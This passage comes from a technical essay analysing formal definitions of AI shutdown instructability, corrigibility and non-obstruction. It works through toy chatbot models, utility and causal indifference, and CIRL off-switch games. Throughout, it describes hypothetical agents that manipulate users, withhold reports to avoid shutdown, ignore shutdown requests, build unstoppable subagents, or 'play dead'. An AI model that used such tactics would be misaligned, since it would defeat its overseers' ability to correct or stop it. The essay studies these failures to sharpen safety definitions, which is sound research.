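Weak instructability holds here exactly when full instructability does, because under every policy half of the users ask for shutdown. Caution is satisfied automatically, because shutdown always has a utility of 0.

The two policies that score −1/2 show why the guarantee needs both obedience and vigilance. A chatbot that manipulates and then obeys keeps running for the users who dislike it, because it has talked them out of asking it to shut down. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate but does the opposite of each request also keeps running for those users. Together with the example of the assistant and its records, these policies show that harm can occur when any one of the three conditions fails, even if the other two hold.

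Manipulate-invert does as well as respect-obey. A user who values the conversation asks it to stop, and it carries on. A user who dislikes the conversation asks it to continue, and it stops. Everybody gets what is best for them, so the policy is aligned, although it does the opposite of every request. Only obedience separates it from respect-obey. It even ensures vigilance, because the users it has misled lose nothing by asking for the wrong thing. (Carey and Everitt credit respect-obey with preserving vigilance "by not manipulating", but by their definition the manipulative policy preserves it too.)

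A policy of manipulating users and then always stopping passes all three conditions. Users who value the conversation ask for a shutdown they don't want, and the others fail to ask for one they do want. The chatbot stops either way, so these mistakes don't affect the outcome. The definition of instructability therefore doesn't exclude manipulation as such. In this model, manipulation itself doesn't lower users' utility. If it lowered their utility by 0.1, they would get −0.1 even after a shutdown, and the policy would fail on caution.

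A different definition of vigilance would exclude this policy. Carey and Everitt informally say that people ask for shutdown whenever "letting the agent proceed" has negative expected utility. This could mean comparing a forced shutdown with a forced continuation, with $U_{S=1}$ in place of $U$ on the left of the inequality. Users with $L=0$ would then always have to ask for shutdown, whatever the chatbot was going to do. All four manipulative policies would fail, and only the chatbot that respects and obeys and the one that respects and always stops would be instructable.

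This version loses the guarantee of benefit, which is a serious drawback. Suppose that continuing is worth 2 to half of the users and −1 to the other half, and that only the chatbot knows which users are in which half. As far as any user can tell, continuing is worth $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5$, so they need not ask for shutdown. A malicious chatbot could then stop for everyone who would have gained and continue for everyone else, for an average of −0.5. It would still be obedient, cautious and, by the alternative definition, vigilance-ensuring. Carey and Everitt's own definition rules it out, because users have to ask for shutdown if they can expect −0.5 from what the chatbot will actually do.

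### When would an aligned agent have to follow instructions?

Manipulate-invert can afford to disobey because it always knows what the user wants. An agent that did not know would seem to need the user's instructions. Carey and Everitt try to capture this in their Theorem 10, a partial converse to the result that instructability implies alignment. It states that an aligned policy is weakly instructable under four conditions:

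- (a) the agent does not always shut down, so $P_\pi(S=0)\neq 1$;
- (b) its second decision determines whether it shuts down, so $P_\pi(D_2=S)=1$;
- (c) it is uncertain about what the human values;
- (d) it is cautious.

Condition (c) says that if there is any chance of a request for shutdown or a lapse in vigilance, then

$$P\big(E[U \mid Pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} \mid Pa^H] \;\big|\; pa^{D_2}\big) > 0$$

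for every observation $pa^{D_2}$ the agent might have when it makes its second decision. It must always be possible, in other words, that shutdown is what the human's information favours. The condition applies to all policies, not only the one in question.

The proof supposes that a policy satisfies (a), (b) and (c) but either fails to ensure vigilance or ignores some request. There is then a chance of a lapse or a request, so by (c) shutdown might be better whatever the agent observes. By (a) and (b), there is some observation at which the agent carries on. It therefore sometimes carries on when shutdown would have been better, which means that it is not aligned. (The published proof refers here to a human who behaves according to $g^H$, which it does not define. The argument works if this is a human who asks for shutdown exactly when the inequality holds.)

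The problem is condition (c). Under an aligned policy the set $A$ is empty, so the inequality never holds and its probability is 0 at every observation. An aligned policy can therefore satisfy (c) only if there is no chance of a request or a lapse. The theorem is true, but it covers only aligned agents that nobody ever asks to shut down, which have no requests to ignore.

The theorem does not cover respect-obey, which should have been the model case. Half of its users ask it to stop, but because it does stop, none of them could do better with a forced shutdown. If (c) is applied to all policies, the theorem does not cover any of the eight policies in the chatbot model. When a chatbot always stops, $U = U_{S=0}$ for every user, so the strict inequality cannot hold. Half of the users still make a request under that policy, so (c) is false for the model as a whole.

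The version in the thesis by Carey has the same condition and the same proof, including the undefined $g^H$.

Making the chance of a request conditional on what the agent observes doesn't fully repair the condition, because the inequality still compares shutdown with what an aligned agent will do. Comparing shutdown with continuing instead isn't enough either, because a request at any one observation would then make the condition require uncertainty at every observation. The respect-obey chatbot would still fail the condition, since a user's request to continue leaves no uncertainty that continuing is better.

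Both changes together do work, at least in models like the chatbot's, where the human's information settles whether the agent will shut down. The new condition, which is in neither the paper nor the thesis, is that whenever the agent's observations are compatible with a request for shutdown, they are also compatible with shutdown being better than continuing:

$$P\big(E[U_{S=1} \mid Pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} \mid Pa^H] \;\big|\; pa^{D_2}\big) > 0.$$

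An aligned agent then has to shut down at every such observation, because otherwise it would sometimes continue when stopping was better. It therefore never ignores a request. Alignment also ensures vigilance, so an aligned agent that is cautious is weakly instructable. Condition (a) is no longer needed, and it was never essential, because a cautious agent that always shuts down is weakly instructable without it.

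The repaired condition distinguishes the chatbot's policies as one would hope. It holds under respect-obey, where a shutdown request shows that the user dislikes the conversation, so stopping may well be better. Under manipulate-invert, a request shows that the user values the conversation, so the chatbot knows that the request is a mistake. The condition then fails, and the theorem doesn't apply.

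The result still doesn't establish whether the agent keeps people well informed. Suppose a chatbot can tell directly which users value the conversation, persuades every user never to ask for shutdown, and stops by itself for those who dislike the conversation. It is aligned and weakly instructable. Its users are vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, because they can count on it to stop, but they no longer play any part in the decision.

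### How close instructability comes to corrigibility

Obedience covers much of the first criterion that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility, that an agent should tolerate and preferably assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. An obedient agent has to make sure it shuts down when asked, which is more than tolerating the request. But the definition covers only shutdown, not what the agent should do if its programmers want to change its goals and leave it running.

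Carey and Everitt argue that obedience also covers the criteria about repairing safety measures and building corrigible subagents. A shutdown request has to lead to $S=0$ with certainty, so the agent can't leave the connection between the request and shutdown broken. It also can't leave subagents running, because $S=0$ means that they have stopped too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats these requirements separately. Its model is an off-switch game in which the agent can disable the switch and act, wait for the human, or shut itself off. The switch counts as functional if waiting and then receiving an instruction to switch off would lead to an off state. The paper covers subagents in a separate multi-step model.

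The criterion that an agent must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers is harder to match. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an instructable agent could still manipulate people's moods, preferences, or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to make up for the harm. For instance, it could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

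They maintain, however, that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't threaten, deceive or withhold information to avoid shutdown. This is too strong, at least for withholding information. Suppose again that half the users would gain 2 from continuing and half would lose 1, and that a report would tell each user which group they are in. If the chatbot shows them the report and obeys them, those who would lose ask it to stop, and the average gain is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 1$. If it suppresses the report, every user can expect to gain 0.5 from continuing, so nobody needs to ask it to stop.

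The chatbot that suppresses the report is obedient and cautious, and its users are vigilant given what they know, so it is instructable. Yet by keeping users ignorant, it has avoided shutdown for half of them and halved the average utility of all users. It is also shutdown aligned, even if it knows which users it is harming, because the definition of alignment refers to the human's information and not the agent's. The guarantee still limits the damage, because if continuing lowered the second group's utility by 3 instead of 1, uninformed users would expect a utility of −0.5 and would have to ask for shutdown.

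*Corrigibility Transformation* summarises vigilance as keeping a human informed enough to request shutdown when it would be beneficial. Most people would probably want this from the condition, but the formula requires less.

In their narrower list of requirements for shutdown buttons, Soares and colleagues say that the agent's utility function must not encourage it to cause the button to be pressed, because they worried that an agent might do something harmful just to get itself shut down. Thorstad leaves this requirement out of his statement of the problem, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Instructability goes further, requiring an obedient agent that is going to carry on to get people to ask for a shutdown they need if they would otherwise fail to ask. The agent may also get them to ask when there is no need, since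 neither vigilance nor alignment penalises unnecessary shutdowns.

Thorstad also requires the agent to pursue its goals competently when there is no reason to shut down. Instructability has no such condition, so a chatbot that always stops counts as instructable in the table.

Formalising the ban on attempted manipulation would probably require a definition of intent. Carey and Everitt chose a definition based on behaviour because it is easier to test. Testing it doesn't require access to the agent's internals or an assumption that the agent maximises any utility function.

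A behavioural definition also makes instructability depend on both the agent and the human. Respect-obey is instructable with the users in the example, but not with users who never ask for anything. It would keep talking to them, and those who disliked the conversation would not be vigilant. Testing the chatbot only on attentive users therefore would not show that it is instructable with everyone. Non-obstruction addresses the separate question of whether the agent remains instructable when the same user's wishes change.

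### Reacting to a request and not resisting it

A response incentive on the shutdown request means that every optimal policy reacts to the request, but it does not guarantee that the policy obeys. For example, a chatbot that does the opposite of every request reacts to all of them. Obeying does not require reacting either, since a chatbot that always stops obeys every shutdown request.

If the developers trained the chatbot to maximise the user's utility $U$, its two optimal policies would be respect-obey and manipulate-invert, each with an average utility of 1/2. Both policies respond to the request, so there is a response incentive on it, but only respect-obey obeys it.

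Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study whether an agent avoids resisting shutdown, which is a weaker property than obedience. They model the agent as moving between states, some of which are "safe" because the agent can't leave them, the main example being shutdown. For agents that are close to optimal, not resisting means reaching a safe state within some number of steps on average. For agents such as language models, which have at least a tiny chance of producing almost any output, it means reaching a safe state with high probability.

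This definition doesn't involve a shutdown request. If the limit is 20 messages, a chatbot could ignore a shutdown request made after the second message, talk the user into withdrawing it, and still meet the definition by stopping after the fifteenth. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their notion lacks the first two conditions of instructability, since an agent may resist for a while or improperly influence the decision to shut it down. Their notion can include something like caution if the modeller counts only harmless shutdowns as safe.

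In exchange, they can prove that the property carries over to new environments. Instructability does not address this, because it is a property of one agent with one human. Suppose every policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best does so in fewer than $N+1$ steps on average, provided it does not "play dead". They prove a comparable result for language models, limiting how much the probability of shutting down can fall when the inputs differ slightly from those in testing.

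An agent plays dead by entering a state that looks almost exactly like a safe one but that it can leave again. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, so an agent that was safe in testing might never shut down in use. Obedience rules this out by definition, because $S=0$ means that the agent has really shut down. But someone still has to define a real shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that switching a system off could be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work on to other agents. They suggest that shutdown should ideally mean that the agent stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly.

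## Non-obstruction: what happens if the human's wishes change

The shutdown definitions so far apply to people whose wishes are fixed, so an agent that satisfies these definitions might still become harmful when those wishes change. In 2020 Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a property that covers a range of goals. An AI system is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if switching it on leaves people no worse off than leaving it off, whichever of those goals they turn out to have.

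Carey and Everitt test two claims about non-obstruction. Turner suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting AI systems to be corrigible. Michael Dennis, in a comment on the proposal, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

### Replacing the human's wishes and requests

Formally, a change in the human's wishes replaces two functions in the shutdown problem. A new function $g^U$ determines the human's utility, and a new function $g^H$ determines what they request, since their requests may change with their wishes. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot might stop asking it to shut down. Every other function and the agent's policy stay the same.

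A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after each of them,

$$E_\pi[U] \ge E_\pi[U_{S=0}],$$

with both sides calculated in the changed model. The human then does at least as well with what the agent is going to do as with a forced shutdown.

At least one copy of the 2023 paper prints a strict inequality here, $>$, but Carey's thesis prints $\ge$, which must be what the theorem needs. An agent that always shuts down is obedient and its users are vigilant, but it can only tie with shutdown, so it fails the strict test. Every other policy would fail too, because if somebody stopped caring about anything, every outcome would be worth 0 to them and all policies would tie.

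Even with the weaker inequality, a well-behaved agent would fail non-obstruction under some changes of mind. Suppose the chatbot's users reverse their tastes, so that those who gained 1 from the conversation now lose 1 and the others now gain 1, but everyone keeps making the same requests. The respect-obey chatbot, which doesn't manipulate anyone and does as users ask, now talks to exactly the people who dislike it. Its average utility is −1/2, compared with 0 for shutdown.

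Carey and Everitt exclude such cases. Let $C$ be 0 if the human is vigilant and 1 if they are not. A change *preserves vigilance* under a policy if, for all background values $\varepsilon$,

$$C(\varepsilon)=0 \;\Longrightarrow\; C_{g^H,\,g^U}(\varepsilon)=0.$$

A change preserves vigilance if anybody who was vigilant before it is still vigilant after it. The reversal of tastes does not, because the users who now dislike the conversation don't ask the chatbot to stop. If they reversed their requests as well, the change would preserve vigilance and the chatbot's average would return to 1/2.

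People can also lose their vigilance by paying less attention to the agent than they used to. Or they may have counted as vigilant only because they never had a reason to ask for shutdown, and then fail to ask when they get one.

### Why obedience and vigilance are enough

By Theorem 14 of the paper, a policy is non-obstructive under every vigilance-preserving change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The proof that these two conditions are sufficient has three steps.

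1. The human was vigilant before the change, and the change preserves vigilance, so they are vigilant afterwards.
2. The agent is still obedient. Obedience concerns what happens under $do(H=0)$, which overrides whatever $g^H$ would have made the human request. Replacing the utility function can't affect whether the agent shuts down either, because utility comes after shutdown in the diagram.
3. The human therefore asks for shutdown whenever they need it and the agent stops, so the earlier proof that instructable agents are beneficial gives the inequality. That proof used caution only in its last line, to show that shutdown was worth at least 0, so caution isn't needed here.

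The first step assumes that people remain vigilant when their wishes change, but whether the agent keeps them vigilant is what one would most like to know. The argument therefore shows only that the agent won't be worse than shutdown for people who do remain vigilant.

### Why a single lapse is too many

For the converse, Carey and Everitt take a policy with a flaw and construct wishes that make the flaw costly.

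**A lapse in vigilance.** Suppose there is some chance that the human fails to ask for shutdown when they should. Let $A$ again be the set of values of $pa^H$, the human's information, at which shutdown would be better for them than what the agent is going to do. The new utility function is

$$g^U = \begin{cases} -\alpha & \text{if } pa^H \in A \text{ and } S \neq 0,\\ \text{the original utility} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

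where $-\alpha$ is lower than any utility in the original model. The human's requests stay as they were.

This change preserves vigilance. It affects only the cases where the human already had reason to stop the agent, and makes running the agent even worse in those cases. It therefore doesn't change who needs to ask for shutdown or who asks for it.

The agent must sometimes run when the human's information is in $A$, because otherwise a forced shutdown would make no difference there. Let $p > 0$ be the probability that it runs in these cases. Then

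$$E_\pi[U] = -\alpha p + r,$$

where $r$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The utility of a forced shutdown doesn't depend on $\alpha$ either, because the penalty applies only when the agent is running. A large enough $\alpha$ therefore pushes the left-hand side of the non-obstruction inequality below the right-hand side.

The chatbot that manipulates its users and always carries on has an average utility of 0 under the original wishes, the same as shutdown. It is therefore not obstructive, even though the users who dislike the conversation fail to ask it to stop. If an unwanted conversation has a utility of −3 instead of −1, the average falls to $(1-3)/2 = -1$. If the utility is −1,001, the average is −500.

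**Disobedience.** Now suppose the human is vigilant but the agent might ignore a request. Carey and Everitt choose one situation where it might do so, have the human request shutdown there, and impose a penalty of $\alpha$ whenever the agent ignores any request.

The proof that this preserves vigilance has a gap, because the model allows requests to be partly random. For example, someone in a different situation might enjoy the conversation, ask the chatbot to stop at random half of the time anyway, and always be ignored. Before the penalty for being ignored, they were vigilant because they had no need to ask. With a heavy penalty, they would be better off on average if the chatbot shut down, so they now count as non-vigilant whenever they don't ask.

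A simpler change that closes the gap is to have the human always ask for shutdown. The human is then vigilant whatever the agent does. If the agent ignores imposed requests with probability $q > 0$, the penalty contributes $-\alpha q$ to expected utility, and a large enough $\alpha$ again makes the agent worse than shutdown.

This part of the proof shows why obedience has to cover requests that nobody currently makes. Even if all of its users enjoy the conversation, a chatbot that never stops can become obstructive as soon as one of them changes their mind and asks it to stop.

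The penalty doesn't need to be large to prove the theorem. Suppose the human cares only about the flaw, assigning utility $-1$ to outcomes where it occurs and 0 to all others. A flaw with probability $p$ then gives an expected utility of $-p$, which is below the 0 they would get from shutdown. Letting the penalty grow also proves that even a rare flaw can take expected utility below any given level.

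### An aligned agent that gets in the way

Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt show this in Proposition 15 with the manipulate-invert chatbot, which manipulates its users into reversing their requests and then does the opposite of what they ask. Under their original wishes, all users get what is best for them. Now suppose the users stop caring about the conversation and only want to be obeyed. Carey and Everitt don't state the payoffs, but their figures follow if being obeyed is worth 1 and being disobeyed is worth −1.

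The chatbot disobeys everybody, so its average is −1. If it were forced to shut down, the half of users who ask it to stop would get what they asked for and the half who ask it to continue would not, so the average would be 0. The change preserves vigilance because the only users who would do better with a forced shutdown are already asking for one.

The table adds another change, in which users keep their original wishes except that a conversation that continues after they ask to stop is worth −3. Shutdown is worth 0 on average in every column, and both changes preserve vigilance under all four policies.

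| Policy | Original wishes | Users only want to be obeyed | Being kept talking costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate-invert | 1/2 | −1 | −3/2 |
| No manipulation, always carry on | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| No manipulation, always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot that always carries on is disobedient, but it passes in the first two columns. A disobedient agent can therefore pass when the list of changes is short. Obedience becomes necessary to pass only when the list includes a wish that would make a disobedient agent fail.

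Carey and Everitt conclude that instructable policies are non-obstructive over "a strictly larger set of interventions" than aligned ones. This is true of guarantees that cover every policy of each kind. All instructable policies are aligned, so any restriction on the changes that makes every aligned policy non-obstructive does the same for every instructable one. It isn't true of each individual policy. Suppose users stop asking for shutdown, and those who dislike the conversation now lose 3 by it. Respect-obey talks to everyone and averages $(1-3)/2=-1$. Manipulate-invert does the opposite of what users ask, so it stops for everyone and does as well as shutdown. Users who become careless might therefore be better off with manipulate-invert. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the change doesn't preserve vigilance under respect-obey.

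### Making shutdown worse instead of making the agent better

Theorem 14 does not require caution, and the assistant that moves a user's records into a format only it can read shows why. Leaving it running is worth −1 to the user and shutting it down is worth −3, so it passes the test. Suppose the user comes to dislike it so much that leaving it running is worth −10. A vigilant user asks it to shut down, it obeys, and the user gets −3, the same as from a forced shutdown. The assistant harms its user in both cases, but no vigilance-preserving change can make it obstructive.

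The formal definition differs here from Turner's idea, which compares switching a system on with leaving it off. Somebody who had never switched the assistant on could still read their records. In the shutdown problem, the forced shutdown comes after the agent's first decision, so the damage to the records appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. A modeller would have to compare the agent with one that does nothing from its first decision onward to recover the original comparison.

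An agent can also stop being cautious because the human changes their mind. Suppose the assistant's user at first has no interest in the records and gains 1 from its other services, while shutdown is worth 0. The assistant is obedient and cautious, and the user is vigilant, so the assistant is fully instructable. If the user later needs the records, the utilities become −1 and −3. The assistant is still obedient and the user still vigilant, but the assistant is no longer cautious or beneficial. Of the three conditions for instructability, only obedience is certain to still hold when people's wishes change, while vigilance is assumed to hold.

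### How much of corrigibility the theorem recovers

Carey and Everitt say that Theorem 14 partly confirms Dennis's conjecture, and that their results vindicate the idea that non-obstruction can motivate corrigibility. The theorem gives a clear reason to want obedience and vigilance. Designers who don't know what people will come to want, but want to be sure the agent will never be worse than shutdown for anyone who stays vigilant, need exactly these two properties.

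But corrigibility in the original sense of Soares and colleagues also rules out attempts to manipulate or deceive, which the theorem doesn't. A chatbot that manipulates every user and then always stops is non-obstructive for all vigilance-preserving changes. The chatbot that suppresses a report telling half of its users that they would be better off not using it is also non-obstructive for these changes, because those users are vigilant given the little they know. Dennis's conjecture therefore holds if "corrigible" means obedient and vigilance-ensuring, but not if it has its original meaning.

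Non-obstruction also doesn't require the agent to be useful. The chatbot that always stops passes under every possible change, whether or not the change preserves vigilance, because the human always does exactly as well with it as under shutdown. People presumably switch an AI system on because they hope to do better than they would under shutdown.

### Is every possible wish a fair test?

The theorem requires the agent to cope with wishes that someone invents, after inspecting its policy, to expose its faults. Carey and Everitt think this justifies their strict definition of instructability, since any lapse means that under some possible wishes people suffer from having failed to control the agent. It could equally be a reason to doubt the test, because hardly anyone has such wishes, and an agent that obeyed all but one request in a trillion would fail.

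A graded version, which is in neither the paper nor the thesis, follows from the same proof. Suppose the agent ignores an imposed shutdown request with probability $q$, and the human's vigilance lapses with probability $v$. Let $K$ be the largest difference between any two utilities that the changed wishes allow. An ignored request or a lapse can then cost at most $K$ compared with shutdown, so for every vigilance-preserving change

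$$E_\pi[U] \ge E_\pi[U_{S=0}] - K(q+v).$$

If $q$ and $v$ are each one in a million and $K$ is 1,000, the agent is at most 0.002 worse than shutdown. Near-perfect obedience and vigilance are therefore nearly as good as perfect ones when the stakes are limited. When $K$ is a billion, the same agent could be 2,000 worse, and people worry about such cases with very capable systems. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short of ensuring vigilance with probability 1, and leave the question of how close is enough in practice to future work.

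The test also inherently favors agents that respond to requests. Replacing the utility function changes nothing that the agent can observe, so a change of mind can affect the agent only through the human's requests. The result would be different if the change affected the variable $L$, which records whether a user values the conversation. A user who stopped valuing the conversation would then be manipulated into asking the manipulate-invert chatbot to continue, and the chatbot would correctly stop. The chatbot fails in Proposition 15 because the human's new wish is to be obeyed, and that wish is unconnected to anything the chatbot responds to.

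Designers may not want an agent that is non-obstructive for every wish. A car whose emergency braking can't be switched off halfway through a stop would fail the test, since some possible driver would rather crash than be overruled. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that users may make unreasonable or harmful requests and that designers have to limit users' control in such cases. Turner's version allows such limits because it applies to a stated set of goals, which need not include that driver's. However, the proof that only obedient agents can pass depends on being able to choose any wish, so it no longer applies once some goals are left out.

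## Four algorithms tested against the shutdown definitions

Obedience, vigilance and caution set a standard for an agent's behaviour without specifying how to build an agent that meets it. Carey and Everitt tested three existing algorithms against this standard (utility indifference, causal indifference and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) and found that all three fall short of full shutdown instructability unless strong assumptions hold. They then proposed a fourth, constrained optimisation, which meets the standard by construction but requires knowledge that designers may not have.

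### Utility indifference

An agent that earns reward only by doing its task loses that reward when it shuts down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for the loss. Let $R^N$ be the reward for the agent's normal task and $R^S$ its reward after a shutdown request. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be its rules for the decisions it makes before and after the human's request $H$. The agent maximises

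$$E[H R^N + (1-H)(R^S + f(\pi_1))],$$

$$\text{where}\quad f(\pi_1) = E[R^N \mid H=1] - E[R^S \mid H=0].$$

The compensation $f$ assumes that the agent will make its best available second decision. (The paper and Carey's thesis both print $R^N$ instead of $R^S$ in the first formula. This must be a slip, because the agent would then gain nothing by shutting down.)

With this compensation, everything that depends on a shutdown request cancels out:

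$$P(H{=}1)\,E[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\,\big(E[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f(\pi_1)\big) = E[R^N \mid H{=}1].$$

The agent therefore makes its first decision as if no shutdown request will come. By the time of its second decision, the compensation is a fixed sum, so $R^S$ can give the agent a reason to obey. For example, if an assistant expects 10 from an uninterrupted task and 0 after shutting down, compensation of 10 means it expects 10 either way.

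Proposition 16 gives four conditions under which the result is *weakly* instructable, with obedience only to requests that actually occur:

1. The human is vigilant after any first decision that maximises $E[R^N \mid H=1]$.
2. The agent can still obey after any such decision.
3. Under every policy, there is some chance of a shutdown request and some chance of none.
4. Under every policy, shutdown is worth at least 0 to the human on average.

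The first and last conditions assume vigilance and caution, so the algorithm itself contributes only obedience. Designers ensure obedience by setting $R^S = -k$ if the agent keeps running and 0 if it stops. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a smallest positive probability of disobedience, and a large enough $k$ makes the expected penalty even at that probability greater than any reward from the task.

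This does not ensure full obedience. If an agent can recognise users who never ask for shutdown, its objective does not penalise ignoring an imposed request from one of them, because that case never arises in the calculation.

### Causal indifference prepares for both cases

The assumption that the agent can still obey is a serious restriction. Suppose the assistant can build an unstoppable subagent that raises its task reward from 10 to 12. Utility indifference scores building it at 12 and not building it at 10, so the assistant builds it. Setting $k$ to 100 makes no difference, because the compensation rises by 100 and cancels the penalty. For the same reason, the assistant doesn't need to maintain equipment that it would use only during shutdown.

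Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, addressed part of this problem with a safety layer for agents that maximise utility. He proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", where his agents have an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, instead has the agent maximise

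$$E[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + E[R^S \mid do(H=0)].$$

The agent scores each policy in two worlds, one where an intervention rules out a shutdown request and one where an intervention imposes it. Its actions can't change which world it is in, so this is a path-specific objective that ignores the path from the first decision to the request. With $k=100$, the score is now $12 - 100 = -88$ for building the subagent and $10 + 0 = 10$ for not building it, so the assistant doesn't build it.

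Proposition 17 shows that causal indifference gives full instructability if an obedient policy exists and, for all sufficiently large $k$, every optimal policy is cautious and ensures vigilance. A single first decision that leaves the agent able to obey is enough, because the penalty steers the agent towards it. Imposing the request also covers users who would never have asked.

Causal indifference's use of interventions closes another loophole, which Carey and Everitt don't discuss. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 in good weather and 0 in bad weather, each equally likely, and the human requests shutdown at random half the time. The agent can install an alert that gets the human to request shutdown exactly when the weather is bad. Under utility indifference, $E[R^N \mid H=1]$ then rises from 5 to 10, because the weather is always good when no request comes, so the agent installs the alert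 in order to influence the request. Under causal indifference, the task is worth 5 with or without the alert. Carey and Everitt draw both methods as though an intervention fixed the request, and say that both remove the incentive to influence it. This is too strong for utility indifference, because it conditions on the request.

### Indifferent agents that manipulate anyway

Even causal indifference can fail to keep people vigilant. In an example from the paper's appendix, half of the users want the agent to keep running and half want it to stop. Users ask for what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case half of those who want it to stop don't ask. The agent's normal reward is 1 for running, plus a bonus $\gamma > 0$ for manipulating.

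Suppose that running is worth 1 to the users who want it and −3 to the others, and that shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. (The utility formula in the paper and the thesis does not give the stated result of −1/4. These payoffs do, and they fit the description of the users.)

| Policy | Which agent chooses it | Users' average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, always run | one that maximises its normal reward | −1 |
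| Manipulate, obey | either kind of indifferent agent | −1/4 |
| Don't manipulate, obey | neither | 1/2 |

If no shutdown request comes, an indifferent agent gets $1+\gamma$ with manipulation and 1 without it. If a request comes, the agent can obey without a penalty whether or not it has manipulated the user. It therefore manipulates and obeys, however small the bonus $\gamma$ is. Half the users gain 1, a quarter lose 3 because they failed to ask for shutdown, and the remaining quarter get 0, so the average is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{3}{4} = -\frac{1}{4}$. An available instructable policy would have averaged $\frac{1}{2}$.

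The agent manipulates people to get the bonus and would do so even if this had no effect on anyone's request. The lost requests are a side effect, as changed opinions were for the recommender with a path-specific objective. Propositions 16 and 17 exclude the example by assuming that the agent's preferred first decision will leave people vigilant, which indifference does not ensure.

Removing the incentive to influence a request therefore does not ensure that the request is informed. An indifferent agent also has no reason to correct a misunderstanding it didn't cause. If explaining its plans would reduce its reward by 0.01, it would say nothing and let people ask for the wrong thing.

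### CIRL and the off-switch game

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent maximises the human's own utility,

$$\max_\pi E_\pi[U],$$

which it has to infer from what the human does. Its designers hoped that such an agent would welcome instructions as evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument precise in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot has three options: it can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −2 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting is worth 4 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. In general, if $U_a$ is the value of the action,

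$$E[\max(U_a, 0)] \ge \max(E[U_a], 0),$$

so a robot assisting a perfectly rational human never does better by bypassing them. If the robot already knew $U_a$, it would gain nothing by waiting.

But if the human gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, waiting is worth $\frac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 10) - \frac{1}{2}(0.2 \times 2) = 3.8$. This is less than the 4 from acting immediately, so the robot bypasses the human because it is trying to benefit them.

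Shutdown alignment requires the agent to stop whenever the human's information favours shutdown. Proposition 18 shows that a CIRL agent meets this requirement if it can work out the human's values from its observations, controls whether it shuts down, and knows what the human knew when making the request, and if the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

The restriction on unnecessary requests seems unneeded, at least if the agent's second decision affects the human only through whether it shuts down. An agent that knows everything the human knows and can always choose to shut down will never keep running when the human could expect to do better with it off, which is all that alignment requires.

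Carey and Everitt suggest that CIRL can lead from alignment to instructability through their Theorem 10. But the theorem as stated covers no aligned agent that might receive a shutdown request. A CIRL chatbot could also adopt the disobedient manipulate-invert policy.

### Private information and the cost of obedience

The off-switch game assumes that the human has all the information the robot has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the robot each have private information. They found that even when the robot assists a perfectly rational human, the best joint strategy may require the robot to bypass the off switch.

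In their main example, someone wants an AI to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following amounts to both of them:

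| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to forbid the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, for an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The two do best when the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, while the human answers as before. This averages $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$, partly because the human can now infer from the AI's waiting that the code is modern.

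Under this strategy, someone who knows only their version number can expect 1.5 on version 1.0 or 2 on version 2.0, so they would not want to force a shutdown, and the AI is aligned relative to that information. But it isn't obedient, because it would run legacy code even if an intervention imposed a shutdown request. The best obedient strategy, which Garber and colleagues do not discuss, is for the AI to switch itself off when it has legacy code and wait when it has modern code. This averages $5/4 = 1.25$, which is 0.5 less than the non-obedient strategy above.

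If the AI could tell the human which code it had, the human could decide correctly every time, and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. But giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange a limited message can each make the AI defer to the human less often in optimal play.

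### A CIRL agent with the wrong model of its user

In Carey and Everitt's counterexample to CIRL, the agent has a mistaken prior (its belief before it has any evidence). A user is equally likely to want shutdown (0), service 1 or service 2. The agent can manipulate the user before hearing a request. Without manipulation, the user reports the right number. A manipulated user reports either the next number in the cycle 0, 1, 2 or the number after that, depending on the user's type, which the agent does not know.

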